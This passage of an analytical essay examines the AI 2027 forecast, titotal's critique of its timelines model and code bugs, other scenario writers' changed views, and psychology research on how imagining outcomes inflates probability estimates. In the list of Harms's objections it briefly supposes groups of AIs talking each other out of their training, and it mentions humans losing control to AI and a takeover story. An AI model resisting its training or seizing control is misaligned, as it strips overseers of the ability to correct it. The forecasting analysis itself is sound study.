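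The December reply gives a fuller answer. If the curve accelerates, a lower horizon today should come with a longer doubling time, because AIs that weak would be further back on the same curve. For example, a horizon ten doublings lower is a little under one second. Each doubling back lengthens the doubling time by a factor of 1/0.9, so the doubling time there would be about 12.9 months, and the horizon would become infinite after 129 months, not 45.

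This addresses the problem with nanosecond horizons. It does less for the published forecast, which started at a horizon of 15 minutes and depended heavily on a 10% figure that the April model treated as certain. titotal also asked why growth should start accelerating later, as it can in the May version. Lifland answered that the case for acceleration is stronger at long horizons.

### What the code did

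titotal's most consequential discovery concerned the speed-up from AI research. The model multiplies the pace of progress by a factor that was about 1.1 in early 2025 and, on Lifland's estimate, 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. titotal ran this backwards. He found that the factor fell to about 0.6 in 2022, so that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than three years earlier. Nikola Jurkovic, Lifland's co-forecaster, had guessed that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. A factor below 1 makes no sense in any case, because it would mean that having AI tools was worse than having none.

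The cause was a bug in the code, which interpolated the whole factor by which AI speeds up research. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the extra speed, which is the factor minus 1. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1, instead of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9. The published model therefore had AI research going more than 50% faster than intended at that point, and it reached the superhuman coder too soon. The team said that testing the model on past dates before publication would have exposed the mistake.

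Another discrepancy was in the benchmarks and gaps model. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to AI scores on RE-Bench to estimate when AIs would match the best humans, with an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. The simulation instead used a range that each forecaster entered himself, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal concluded that the benchmarks part of the model had no effect on its output.

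The team answered that they had used the fitted curve to inform the forecasts and adjusted them by judgement, and they edited the text to say so. titotal also had to correct his own initial claim that the write-up left these ranges out. But the team agreed that the step served little purpose. It was partly left over from a version they built before METR published its time-horizon trend, and they dropped it from the next model.

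titotal also looked at the graph the team had posted on the website and on Twitter, which showed METR's data points and a curve rising to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Neither of the models had produced it. The caption said each doubling was 15% easier than the last, whereas the model used 10%, and the website version put the latest AI at 30 minutes when METR had measured 15. Alexander and Kokotajlo had meanwhile pointed to new AI results that landed on the curve as support for their forecast, although Kokotajlo said it was far too early to call.

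According to the *Response to titotal's critique*, Lifland had meant to replace the curve with a real trajectory from the model but ran out of time. While preparing the reply, the team found that the code drawing the graph also had a bug, so the curve didn't have the shape its caption described. They apologised, but thought titotal had made too much of it. The curve on the graph was higher in 2025 than the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027, so a new AI that landed on the curve was ahead of that path. If they had drawn the right line, the new results would have looked like better evidence for short timelines.

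That is correct about the direction, but it doesn't help much with the disputed question of whether growth was accelerating. The authors say the new results were mostly evidence about how fast the horizon was doubling.

### The argument over acceleration

Lifland removed one of the authors' arguments for faster-than-exponential growth after titotal criticised it. The authors had expected acceleration partly because companies were releasing models sooner after training them, with a rumoured gap of seven months for GPT-4 and about one month for xAI's Grok 3. titotal showed that the shrinking gap is, if anything, evidence against acceleration. If two models come out twelve months apart, the first seven months after its training ended and the second one month after, then their training ended eighteen months apart, so the real pace of improvement was slower than the release dates suggest.

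The team kept the conclusion and by December held it more firmly, writing that they should have given acceleration more than the 45% they gave it in April. Their main reason was the one Lifland gave Filan, that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. They added that titotal and some others meant something different by a horizon. titotal had taken an infinite horizon to mean doing a task that would take a human forever, while the team meant only that the AI succeeds at 80% or more of human tasks of any length, within limits on time and computing power.

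titotal's best objection survives this clarification, because it concerns the curve on the way there. On the team's central settings, the horizon goes from a thousand years of work to ten thousand in about five weeks. He asked what could happen in those five weeks to make an AI so much more reliable. The supply of chips, data and researchers would hardly have changed, and the model counts the help from AI researchers separately.

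The team's answer builds on Lifland's point that very long tasks need few new skills, so an AI that gets better at breaking up a project or noticing mistakes should improve at many such tasks together. This intuition about how skills generalise can't be checked until AIs can do tasks that long. Lifland tried to test his own intuition by estimating how hard various doublings of task length were before working out what his answers implied. They implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last when he compared hours with weeks, and 30% easier when he compared weeks with years. He kept a single figure of 8% for the new model because 30% fitted past progress badly.

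### Does a model behind the story inform or mislead?

titotal didn't mind people writing speculative stories or building rough models. He objected to what happens when someone attaches one to the other. AI 2027 came with five research supplements, charts and code, and he thought this made a guess look like an established result. He knew of people who were making life decisions because of it. He declined to offer a forecast of his own, saying that precise dates would only make people overconfident, and he recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

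The authors replied that nobody can avoid guessing when AGI will arrive. Someone considering law school, for example, has to pay now for benefits spread over decades. They might think there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives while they are studying, and go anyway. They would be acting as if AGI were far away if they ignored it as speculative, and as if it might be close if they avoided all expensive commitments. The team agreed that plans should be robust, but said they also have to be robust to AGI arriving soon. They compared the scenario to the war games in which American officers rehearse an invasion of Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would follow the script.

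One LessWrong reader wasn't satisfied with the defence that this was the least bad model available. The reader argued that if the result is very sensitive to a few numbers, and the authors choose those numbers because they feel right, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland said he had tried not to tune the settings to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He was also reluctant to add a prominent warning that the forecast relied on judgement, because he feared people outside his circle would dismiss it altogether. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning, and that other forecasters' failure to give such warnings had frustrated him. The team later added the warning.

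Other readers were less critical of the team. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply on LessWrong, praises titotal's technical work but finds him much more confident in his philosophical conclusions than about the timelines. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz thought the exchange had gone as it should, because publishing a wrong answer at length is how one gets such careful criticism.

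The models did more than restate what their authors already thought, since Lifland's gave earlier dates than he had expected. Johnson's result makes that surprise less impressive, because the dates came largely from two assumptions about acceleration. Lifland therefore learned mainly where his assumptions led, and only secondarily what METR's data implied. That is useful to know, and writing a story is supposed to help its author in much the same way.

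For readers, titotal has the stronger argument. The team defended its errors as normal for the field, and Kokotajlo's examples support this. He had once found that another forecaster's estimate of the cost of running advanced AI was eight to ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4's, which he thought was far too high. The team also said that correcting some key settings in Tom Davidson's takeoff model would move its date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. If mistakes of that size are normal, readers can expect some in the next model too, and have little reason to care which month it predicts.

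### What the scenario left out

Most of these corrections replaced one number or formula with a better one. A scenario can also be wrong because it omits something that would change the course of events, and fixing the arithmetic won't reveal that. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, part of a series in which each writer speaks only for themselves, Max Harms looked for such omissions. He went through the scenario month by month and said where he expected events to go differently.

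Harms's main complaint was that the story has one American company well ahead of the others. He thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together and would stay close because of what he called slipstream effects, in which researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish results, and spies steal what they can. The scenario instead assumes that the leader pulls away because it has the best AI to help with its research. Harms pointed out that OpenAI had once been the clear leader and no longer was.

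He also expected obstacles that the scenario doesn't mention:

- As the number of AI workers grows, checking and combining their work would take up more and more of the computing power.
- Groups of AIs might start talking each other out of their training, in a rebellion that spreads from one to the next.
- Tension over Taiwan, perhaps a blockade, would disrupt the supply of chips.
- China might catch up or take the lead by August 2027, despite having fewer chips, because it would combine its companies' efforts while the American ones went on competing.

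A rewritten story could include details like these, which a timelines model would probably leave out. They made little difference to Harms's dates. He expected progress to be slightly slower than in the scenario and thought humans would most likely lose control in 2028 instead of late 2027.

A member of the AI 2027 team, apparently Kokotajlo, replied to Harms on LessWrong. He agreed with him, writing that over the previous six months he had come to think the race was more "neck-and-neck" than he had realised, and that this counted against the scenario. He had changed his mind before reading Harms, and the reason he mentioned was that OpenAI had faltered. He still thought a single leader was a reasonable guess for 2027, because a close race now might well turn into a lead of a couple of months within a few years. He added that the team didn't lump the companies together in its war games.

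Harms did get a concession on robots. He thought the scenario relied too much on humanoids, since a superintelligence designing workers from scratch might prefer smaller bodies with long arms, or four legs with wheels for feet. The author agreed that this was a good point and said the story should have put less emphasis on humanoids, though they would still be a sensible choice if only a few designs could be mass-produced. The criticism changed how the author would tell the story, but not when anything in it happens.

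An omission can matter more than that. One reader of the December reply, an AI safety researcher, thought it more likely than not that superintelligence would need at least one further technical breakthrough, and criticized the model for assuming that none is needed. As an invented example, suppose a model gives a 50% chance of some milestone within four years, but there is an even chance that a breakthrough must come first. If the breakthrough has a 10% chance of arriving each year, it has a 34% chance of arriving within four years. Even if it caused no further delay, the overall chance of the milestone would fall to 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 34% × 50%, or about 34%. Fitting METR's curve more carefully can't provide such an estimate, because the curve contains no information about breakthroughs that haven't been needed yet.

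Johnson also said the model extended its trends without accounting for whether there would be enough chips for the experiments or enough labour to run them. Lifland's May update added a supply of labour and an accumulating stock of research. The team said its next model would also allow for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out. The *Response to titotal’s critique* links the more detailed treatment of automation to the poor fit with the past that titotal had found, so here criticism does seem to have helped add a new mechanism to the model.

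The team most wanted people to reply with scenarios of their own. Lifland told Filan on AXRP that AI 2027 was meant partly to give people something concrete to disagree with and build on, and that he found it kind of crazy that nobody had written a scenario like it before. The team ran a contest to encourage others. titotal responded with a story called "Slopworld", which the authors recommend as a guide to the future he expects, but he says it isn't a forecast. A rival scenario presented as a forecast would test AI 2027's story as titotal's code tested its model. In December the authors were still remarking that very few people even try to predict the future of AI.

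### How far the forecasts moved

The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. The authors then reran the April time-horizon model with Lifland's settings and the corrections in place:

| | April 2025 model | After the corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median date for a superhuman coder | August 2027 | November 2029 |
| Chance of one by the end of 2027 | about 55% | about 30% |

The median moved by 27 months. Fixing the bug in the research speed-up accounted for nine of them. The rest came from fixing the other problems that titotal and Johnson had pointed out, plus a few small improvements the team had thought of on its own.

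The criticism had a smaller effect on what the authors believed, and that effect is harder to measure. In their first reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that the critique wasn't strong enough to move their overall median significantly. Lifland later edited the comment to say that it plausibly would. By July his median for AGI was two years later than before, but he didn't say how much of the change came from the corrections and how much from the evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down.

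The size of that change is odd. In April he had already forecast the superhuman coder for 2030, later than either model's date, to allow for whatever the models left out. The corrected model's date of November 2029 was close to that forecast. If his allowance had been for mistakes like these, he should have been able to reduce it once they were found and keep his date. He moved it later anyway, perhaps because the allowance was for other things, or because the evidence about programmers caused much of the change.

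There is no record of Kokotajlo changing his median in response to titotal or Johnson. At the time of the first reply, he hadn't yet looked closely at Lifland's updated model. He next changed his median in August 2025, after the conversation with Greenblatt. Mowshowitz's analysis of the critique attributes Kokotajlo's earlier move from 2027 to 2028 to events since the scenario came out, but Kokotajlo had announced that move before publication.

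The team corrected the supplements, replaced the misleading graph and added notes about what the forecast meant, but didn't change the scenario's plot, in which the superhuman coder still arrives in March 2027.

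## Other scenario writers: how many report a changed view

Kokotajlo and his colleagues encourage other people to write scenarios, so their own reports of learning from the method are a poor guide to how often it changes writers' views. The count below therefore covers other people who wrote long, concrete AI stories, and it includes a changed view only if the writers reported it themselves.

The sample is three pieces of writing. Ruby (2023) modelled *What 2025 looks like*, a LessWrong post, on Kokotajlo's 2021 post. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the successor to AI 2027, and its team includes several of the same people. In a late 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Ryan Greenblatt wrote out a month-by-month path to extremely capable AI in early 2027. His post is a related case but not quite a scenario, because he was testing Anthropic's prediction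 and thought the path unlikely.

| Piece | View stated before | View stated after | Cause the author gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *What 2025 looks like*, by Ruby | Only the story itself | Would "likely write something different" | None; mentions two events in the news |
| *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project | No list of earlier priorities | Writing "changed our current policy priorities" | Writing out the plan |
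| Path to early 2027, on the Redwood Research blog | No earlier figure | About 6% likely | Trends in AI progress |

Two of the three state that a view changed, and one attributes the change to the writing. None gives a date or probability from both before and after the writing. Even if these three were a random sample of all AI scenarios, one in three would fit a true share attributing a changed view to the writing of anywhere from about 1% to about 90%.

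The sample also leaves out some of the best-known stories. Alexander named Rudolf Laine and Joshua Clymer as predecessors when he launched AI 2027 on Astral Codex Ten, but the count includes neither Laine's *A history of the future, 2025-2040* (2025), which came out two months before AI 2027, nor Clymer's story about an AI takeover within two years. It also excludes the failure stories by Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, the AI Impacts vignettes, and the scenarios people wrote in answer to AI 2027. It therefore doesn't show whether any of these writers changed their minds.

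The three pieces aren't independent either. Greenblatt is one of the six named authors of *AI 2040*, and Ruby was following Kokotajlo's example. Adding the 2021 story and *AI 2027*, whose authors also say they learned from the writing, raises the count to three of five, but Kokotajlo was an author of all three of those counted.

### Six weeks in 2023

Ruby wrote almost all of *What 2025 looks like* in mid-March 2023 and posted it on 1 May. Between those dates, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published an article in TIME. Ruby mentioned both and added that "weirdly, after just six weeks" the story would probably come out differently.

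Ruby doesn't quantify the change or say outright that the letter and the article caused it, but mentions them in the sentence before, which suggests that they mattered. Ruby had started the story to get oriented to what was about to happen, and whatever the writing contributed to that, something else had superseded it within six weeks. The AI 2027 team worked for much longer than six weeks, so its members must have gone through several such periods before they published.

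### A plan with a missing step

*AI 2040* is an odd source of evidence for a changed forecast because its authors call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, who did some of the writing but isn't a named author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the authors have the United States make only good decisions, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, which includes trying to cheat.

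The year in the title isn't a forecast even within those rules. In 2040 the governments hand final control over matters such as nuclear weapons to AIs that they have good reason to trust, and an intelligence explosion follows soon after. Alexander says the timing of the explosion is "just for narrative flow", and that he would give the AIs until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

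The authors say the writing changed their recommendations, once they saw that their pause depended on technology for checking compliance. Alexander estimates that this technology would take one to two years to develop. A government that waited to develop it until it wanted a treaty would have to spend that time racing or sign a deal it couldn't check.

The AI Futures Project reported this by October 2025, at least eight months before it published the scenario, so it wasn't reconstructing the lesson after a successful launch. It also gave a specific cause. The writers may not have needed a story to find the problem, since an arms control specialist would probably have asked about inspection early in any conversation about a treaty. Alexander has since recommended grants to organisations working on the technology, though he doesn't attribute those recommendations to the scenario.

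### What the plan's readers found

Writing AI 2040 in great detail still left at least one step missing. In the epilogue, superintelligent AIs help governments settle rules for space, including a ban on torture, which requires someone to work out what counts as a bad experience. One reader asked how the AIs had become so good at philosophy, which the rest of the plan doesn't explain. The reader thought at least two of the authors already shared the worry that future AIs might not be good at it.

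In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, an author replied that this was a big concern and that the team should have "written (and thought) about this more carefully". One of the plan's supplements does discuss the problem, and the author added that people in the story would have years to work on it with AIs of roughly human ability. Still, the authors had taken the story to a point where its ending depended on this ability without asking where it came from. The same thing happened in 2021, when Kokotajlo raised the question of what governments would do and then published a story in which they did too little.

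Another exchange concerned a rule that companies must publish their research. The team expects this to slow the search for better algorithms, because a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its rivals can copy at once. According to a commenter in the same discussion, a podcast host argued to Romeo Dean, one of the authors, that the rule might instead speed up the work by attracting researchers, who like to publish. Dean found this compelling and said that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. The commenter thought the team already believed this, so Dean may have been clarifying the plan rather than changing his mind.

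In one reply, an author's beliefs clearly shaped the scenario rather than the reverse. A reader asked why brain-computer interfaces played such a small part when they might make people far more intelligent. The author answered that he didn't expect such a large effect, and that if he had, he would probably have written a different scenario.

Kokotajlo did change his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare's introduction to a podcast interview with him. He did so after the plan was finished, so he was probably learning from how people received it.

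### Greenblatt's path to early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at many times human speed. Anthropic had said almost nothing about the steps that would lead there, so Greenblatt wrote out what would have to happen in 2026 for the forecast to come true.

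He took the pace from AI 2027. As he understood it, powerful AI appears in that story in September 2027, and he judged that real AI systems in October 2025 were about where the story had put them in June 2025. That left 27 months of the story, but Anthropic's prediction of March 2027 was only 17 months away. He therefore shortened the rest of the story to about 60% of its length (17/27) and worked backwards from March 2027.

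| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AIs can do at the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Usually complete engineering tasks of about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually complete tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually complete tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually complete tasks that take many months |
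| December 2026 | Not stated | Automate research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not stated | Automate AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Not stated | Powerful AI |

Counting a working day as eight hours, task length in this path doubles about every two months until March 2026 and then in less than a month. It had never grown that fast before. If METR's trend held, AIs would complete 16-hour tasks from its test suite half the time by the end of 2026. Greenblatt guessed that the equivalent for real work inside an AI company was half as long, or one working day. He therefore expected December 2026 to look roughly like March 2026 in the path, and gave powerful AI by early 2027 a probability of about 6%.

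Writing the scenario seems to have laid out his view without changing it. He gives no earlier probability for the same event, and he says his main reason is that the path requires much faster progress than several trends indicate. He could have made that argument without writing the milestones between October 2025 and March 2027. He was also reconstructing what somebody else ought to believe, which gave him less reason to be persuaded by the path.

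Greenblatt does mention two other influences in the post, both from other people. The 6% already includes some deference to forecasters who expect powerful AI very soon. He was also somewhat sympathetic to an argument he had recently heard, that AIs had gone from nearly useless to decent at extended programming work in eighteen months, so another eighteen might be enough to automate it. He thought he should be less certain because the trends he relied on covered a short period.

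Writing the path did let Greenblatt say in advance what would change his mind. If AIs were speeding up engineers about threefold by June 2026 and usually finishing tasks of several weeks, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15%. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his timeline slightly later. Outsiders could start checking his path against events within months, whereas they could not check Anthropic's original prediction until its deadline.

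### A change that came from watching AI

Greenblatt's next big update came in early 2026, mostly in February, when his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 rose from around 15% to a little under 30%. He documented the change in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering).

His view changed because of the AI performance he observed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were better than he had expected, and then Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again. He had seen AIs finish programming projects that would take people months or years, when the AI could easily check its own work. He had expected AIs to handle tasks of this kind that were about four times longer than those in METR's suite, but the factor now looked closer to 20.

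Some of the evidence came from his own experiments. He set AIs to work on two software projects that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years, and they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research problem, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, held back mostly by poor ideas and poor judgement about which to pursue. He also lists AIs' poor taste and judgement in many fields as evidence against shorter timelines, and thought these were improving more slowly than AIs' general ability to work alone.

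The size of the change depends on how the milestone is defined. Greenblatt gave 30% to a weaker definition, under which a company would rather fire everyone working on AI research than go back to the AI of 2020. He gave perhaps 26% to full automation, under which firing them would slow progress by only about 5%. Going from 15% to 26% roughly doubles the odds, from 15:85 to 26:74. To justify that change, what he saw in early 2026 must have been about twice as likely if full automation arrives by the end of 2028 as if it doesn't.

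No scenario author in the sample has reported a comparable effect from writing. Greenblatt does not change his forecasts carelessly. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Greenblatt came second out of 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest.

But Greenblatt also says that his views had moved "a moderate amount" towards longer timelines in the previous week because he had thought about them more, with no new observation that would explain the change. This supports the idea that reflection alone can change a forecast, which is what scenario writing would have to do. It also makes small changes hard to interpret, because a shift of a few months in an author's median over a long writing project could be the same kind of drift.

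### Why silence proves little

A count like this one can easily miss a change. The AI 2040 team's announcement of the scenario doesn't mention that any author learned anything, so someone who read only the announcement would have wrongly recorded "no change." The statement about policy priorities is in a separate essay, which the team published long before the scenario to promote a method for testing policies.

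A story has no natural place for its author to report a changed view. Kokotajlo described what he had learned in 2021 in an introduction and in replies to comments, and Alexander published his lessons from AI 2027 in a separate blog post. An author who didn't write a preface or answer comments may have learned just as much.

Many authors also have no earlier forecast to compare with. Kokotajlo told Sun that in a story-writing exercise he took part in, he and some others put dates on events, but many treated it as ordinary fiction and wrote about a character's day, such as a woman in 2035 talking to her AI husband. Writing a story like that might change how its author feels about the future without changing a forecast, because the author may never have made one. Writers who do have forecasts may forget them, as Lifland forgot some of his reasons, or may not notice a gradual change.

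For these reasons, even a much larger count of public statements wouldn't show how often writing a scenario changes its author's views. If writing changed the views of 60% of authors and a quarter of those said so publicly, 15% of all authors would have made such a statement. The share would also be 15% if writing changed the views of only 20% and three-quarters of those said so. Counting statements can't distinguish these cases, because nobody has measured how often authors who change their minds mention it.

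### Why enthusiasts may say too much

The opposite error, counting too many changed views, is also possible. The AI Futures Project ends the essay on its changed priorities by challenging readers to put their own policies through the same test. The essay lists six kinds of weakness that writing a scenario can expose, but only one of the six examples, the missing inspection technology, describes something that happened to the authors. The other five criticize proposals such as retraining workers whose jobs AI takes, or relying on liability law during a race with China. These criticisms may be fair, but the authors could have held them before writing any scenario.

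People who have spent a long time on a project also have a motive to believe it taught them something. The AI 2040 team had spent most of its time on the scenario for a year. A staff member at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had worked on the project for many months and wrote in the LessWrong discussion that gaming out the plan illuminated a huge number of crucial considerations. The staff member didn't say in the comment which of these were new to them, or what they had thought before.

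Someone who already half believed that inspection mattered before writing it into a plot might sincerely exaggerate the change and remember it as a discovery. The AI 2040 authors published no list of their priorities from before they began, so nobody can tell how far verification technology rose among them. Their account is still more convincing than general praise for the method, because they identified the step in the plan that failed and what they added to repair it.

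The authors also warn in their essay that a story can leave its writer too attached to one version of the future, and they admitted to gaps when readers found them. People who were only promoting the method would have less reason to do either.

Workshop organisers could measure the effect better than anyone counting published remarks. They could ask every participant for a median and a few probabilities before and after the writing, then publish all the answers. The results would include people whose forecasts didn't move and people who never post their stories.

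## Experiments on imagining and explaining future events

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test on scenario writers, but psychologists have run simpler experiments since the 1970s. They assign one group to imagine or explain an outcome and another group to imagine a different one, then ask everyone the same question about what will happen. Because both groups are judging the same event, the merits of the outcomes can't explain a difference between their forecasts.

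### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Hirt and Markman's *Multiple Explanation* (1995) credits the first demonstration to Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz in 1977. Participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and wrote explanations of why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Participants knew the event was hypothetical, but those who had explained it still thought the patient was more likely to do it.

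Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an outcome was enough to change people's expectations, or whether they also had to explain it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter win thought a Carter win more likely than those who imagined a Ford win did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major post-season game, but the two groups' predictions of its season record didn't differ. In both experiments, students who also explained the imagined event gave the same forecasts as students who only imagined it.

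So the careful causal reasoning in a scenario may not be what persuades its author, and may not protect the author from being persuaded either. Carroll's groups were small, though. If he divided the 97 students evenly by candidate and by whether they explained the result, each group had about 24 people. One of his two football measures also showed no effect.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found in 1982 that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance. The cable result is weaker evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more probable, since imagining cable television may simply have made people want it.

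Hirt and Markman list further experiments on sporting events, theories about society and the participants' own success at solving anagrams. In one, people who had explained a theory remained more confident in it a week later. Tešić and Hahn also treat the effect as well established, writing that explanations have consistently raised people's confidence in what is explained. But the same few researchers ran many of the original studies.

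### Assuming that the story has come true

The usual account of the effect is that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of reasons for it, and reasons come easily to someone who has just explained it. Derek Koehler proposed a different account in his review of these studies, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). In his account, people explain an outcome by temporarily assuming it is true and seeing how well the evidence fits. They look for and interpret evidence under that assumption, and neglect the alternatives. Koehler concluded that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

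This is close to how Kokotajlo and the AI 2027 team worked, writing each period as if the earlier ones had come true. The method is reasonable, since "how likely is this in 2026, given my story of 2025?" is a good question. But an author may later treat the answer as a forecast that doesn't depend on the 2025 story being true.

Suppose a story has five steps, each with an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. Each step looks likely to the author, but the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For the whole story to have an 80% chance, each step would need a chance of about 96%.

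The story's final event could also happen in some other way, so its probability is higher than the story's 33%. If the event has a 30% chance of happening when the story breaks down at any point, its overall chance is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.30, or about 53%. An author who comes away feeling that the event is 80% likely is much too confident, and a critic who multiplies the steps and puts it at 33% is much too dismissive.

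### Adding a cause to an event

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment in which many of the participants wrote or used scenarios for a living. They asked some people how likely an event was, and asked others about the same event with a possible cause added. The first row below comes from 245 students at the University of British Columbia. The other two come from 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. All the events were set in 1983.

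| Event alone | Average estimate | Event with a cause | Average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes such a flood | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

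Any future with both an invasion and a suspension of relations also includes a suspension, so the longer description can't be more probable than the shorter one. Yet the forecasters rated the longer description more than three times as likely.

The forecasters can be defended up to a point. Each saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland were also given a believable way for relations to break down, and someone who hadn't considered it should raise their estimate. The two averages can't both be right, but perhaps the forecasters who saw the bare event estimated too low. Scenario writers hope for this benefit, but the experiment can't separate it from the bias. Neither event happened in 1983, which hardly helps settle the question because both estimates were under 1%.

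Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible and help set limits on its probability, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. Scenarios are biased towards outcomes that arrive through a series of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds, over equally probable outcomes that can arrive in many unlikely ways, such as a plan that fails. Advanced AI arriving on schedule is the first kind of outcome. A delay is the second kind, since it could come from a war, a chip shortage, a new law or an unforeseen technical obstacle, and each of these may seem too unlikely to include in the story. If this bias affects AI scenarios, it should make their authors' timelines too short.

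They also tested whether asking for counts instead of percentages reduced the error. They told 147 students about a health survey and asked what percentage of the men in it had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Nearly two-thirds gave a higher figure for the second question, which is impossible. When they described a survey of 100 men and asked for the number in each group, only 25% made the mistake. The share fell to 11% among people who also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

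The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many biases of this kind disappear when the questions are about frequencies. Jason Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's general approach but not with his wish to discredit Kahneman and Tversky's findings. In the health survey, asking for numbers of men made the error much less common but did not eliminate it. The timelines models that Lifland built alongside AI 2027 have a similar advantage over the story, since they simulate many futures and count how many reach the milestone by a given date. The count is only as reliable as the models' assumptions, but it gives vivid futures no extra weight.

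### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts for almost twenty years and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand theories. The foxes were better forecasters, except when he had the experts work through scenarios.

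Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes the exercise on whether Canada would break up, held when Quebec was having a referendum on independence. The experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, and these added up to 100%, as they should. Then they judged a large number of more specific possibilities that combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. These probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for the foxes.

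The economist Bryan Caplan adds on Econlib (2006) that Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy, and that the foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected. The hedgehogs were less affected because they tended to scoff at odd possibilities.

Making the experts bring their probabilities back to a total of 100% didn't undo the damage. In an invented example, an expert gives Canada a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of staying together. Asked about four routes to a break-up, the expert finds each believable and gives each 15%, but leaves the 80% unchanged, so the total is 140%. Scaling everything down proportionally to 100% leaves a 43% chance of a break-up, more than twice the original figure, though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada. In the real exercise, the foxes' adjusted forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

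Canada stayed together, and according to Caplan the exercise raised the experts' probabilities for things that didn't happen. The loss of accuracy therefore depends partly on which questions were asked. If Tetlock had run the exercise in 1988 on whether the Soviet Union would break up, paying more attention to odd possibilities might have improved the forecasts. But probabilities that add up to more than 100% are a mistake whatever happened in Canada or Japan.

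The result is awkward for expert scenario authors, because knowing the subject and keeping an open mind seem to have made the problem worse. It's hard to say whether the AI 2027 authors are foxes or hedgehogs. They revise their forecasts often, as foxes do, but one big idea, that AI will automate its own development, drives most of their story. Outsiders also can't check what their probabilities add up to, because they published a single story with two endings rather than a full set of possibilities with a probability for each.

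### Explaining more than one outcome

Hirt and Markman looked for a way to remove the bias. In their first study, each of the 307 students in the final sample read about a successful and an unsuccessful fire fighter and how both had answered questions about taking risks. The psychologists had balanced the answers so that they gave no reason to link risk-taking with success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better fire fighters, others why they might make worse ones, and others why risk-taking might make no difference. Another group explained two of these possibilities in turn, and a control group did mathematics problems. All the students then estimated the real correlation between risk-taking and success as a fire fighter, on a scale from −1 to 1.

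| What the students explained | Average estimate of the correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.32 |
| Only why risk-takers do better | 0.65 |
| Only why risk-takers do worse | −0.17 |
| Only why it makes no difference | 0.29 |
| Any two of these, in either order | 0.26 to 0.33 |

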